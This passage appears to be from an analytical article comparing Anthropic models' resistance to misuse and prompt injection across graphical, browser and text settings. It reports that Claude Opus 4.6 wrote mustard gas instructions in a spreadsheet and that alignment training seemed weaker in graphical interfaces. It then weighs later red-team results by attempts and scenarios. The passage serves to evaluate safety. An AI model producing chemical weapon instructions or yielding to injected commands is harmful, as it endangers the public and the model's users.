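Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether users could misuse the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that some harmful behaviour seen in graphical interfaces was much rarer or absent in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in graphical interfaces. Misuse is a different threat from prompt injection, but both results suggest that a good score in text or code does not mean the model will do as well in a graphical interface.

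The figures for later models look much better but come from different tests. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but attackers had only 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and it seems to apply to Anthropic's own software, which may include extra protections.

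Opus 5 is probably much harder to attack than Opus 4.6, but the tests differ too much to tell by how much. A browser is a narrower setting than a desktop, and 15 attempts are far fewer than 200. Gray Swan's benchmark also includes coding, where Opus 4.6 had already resisted every attack in Anthropic's test. A direct comparison would test the newer models on the same graphical scenarios and allow the same 200 attempts, both with and without safeguards.
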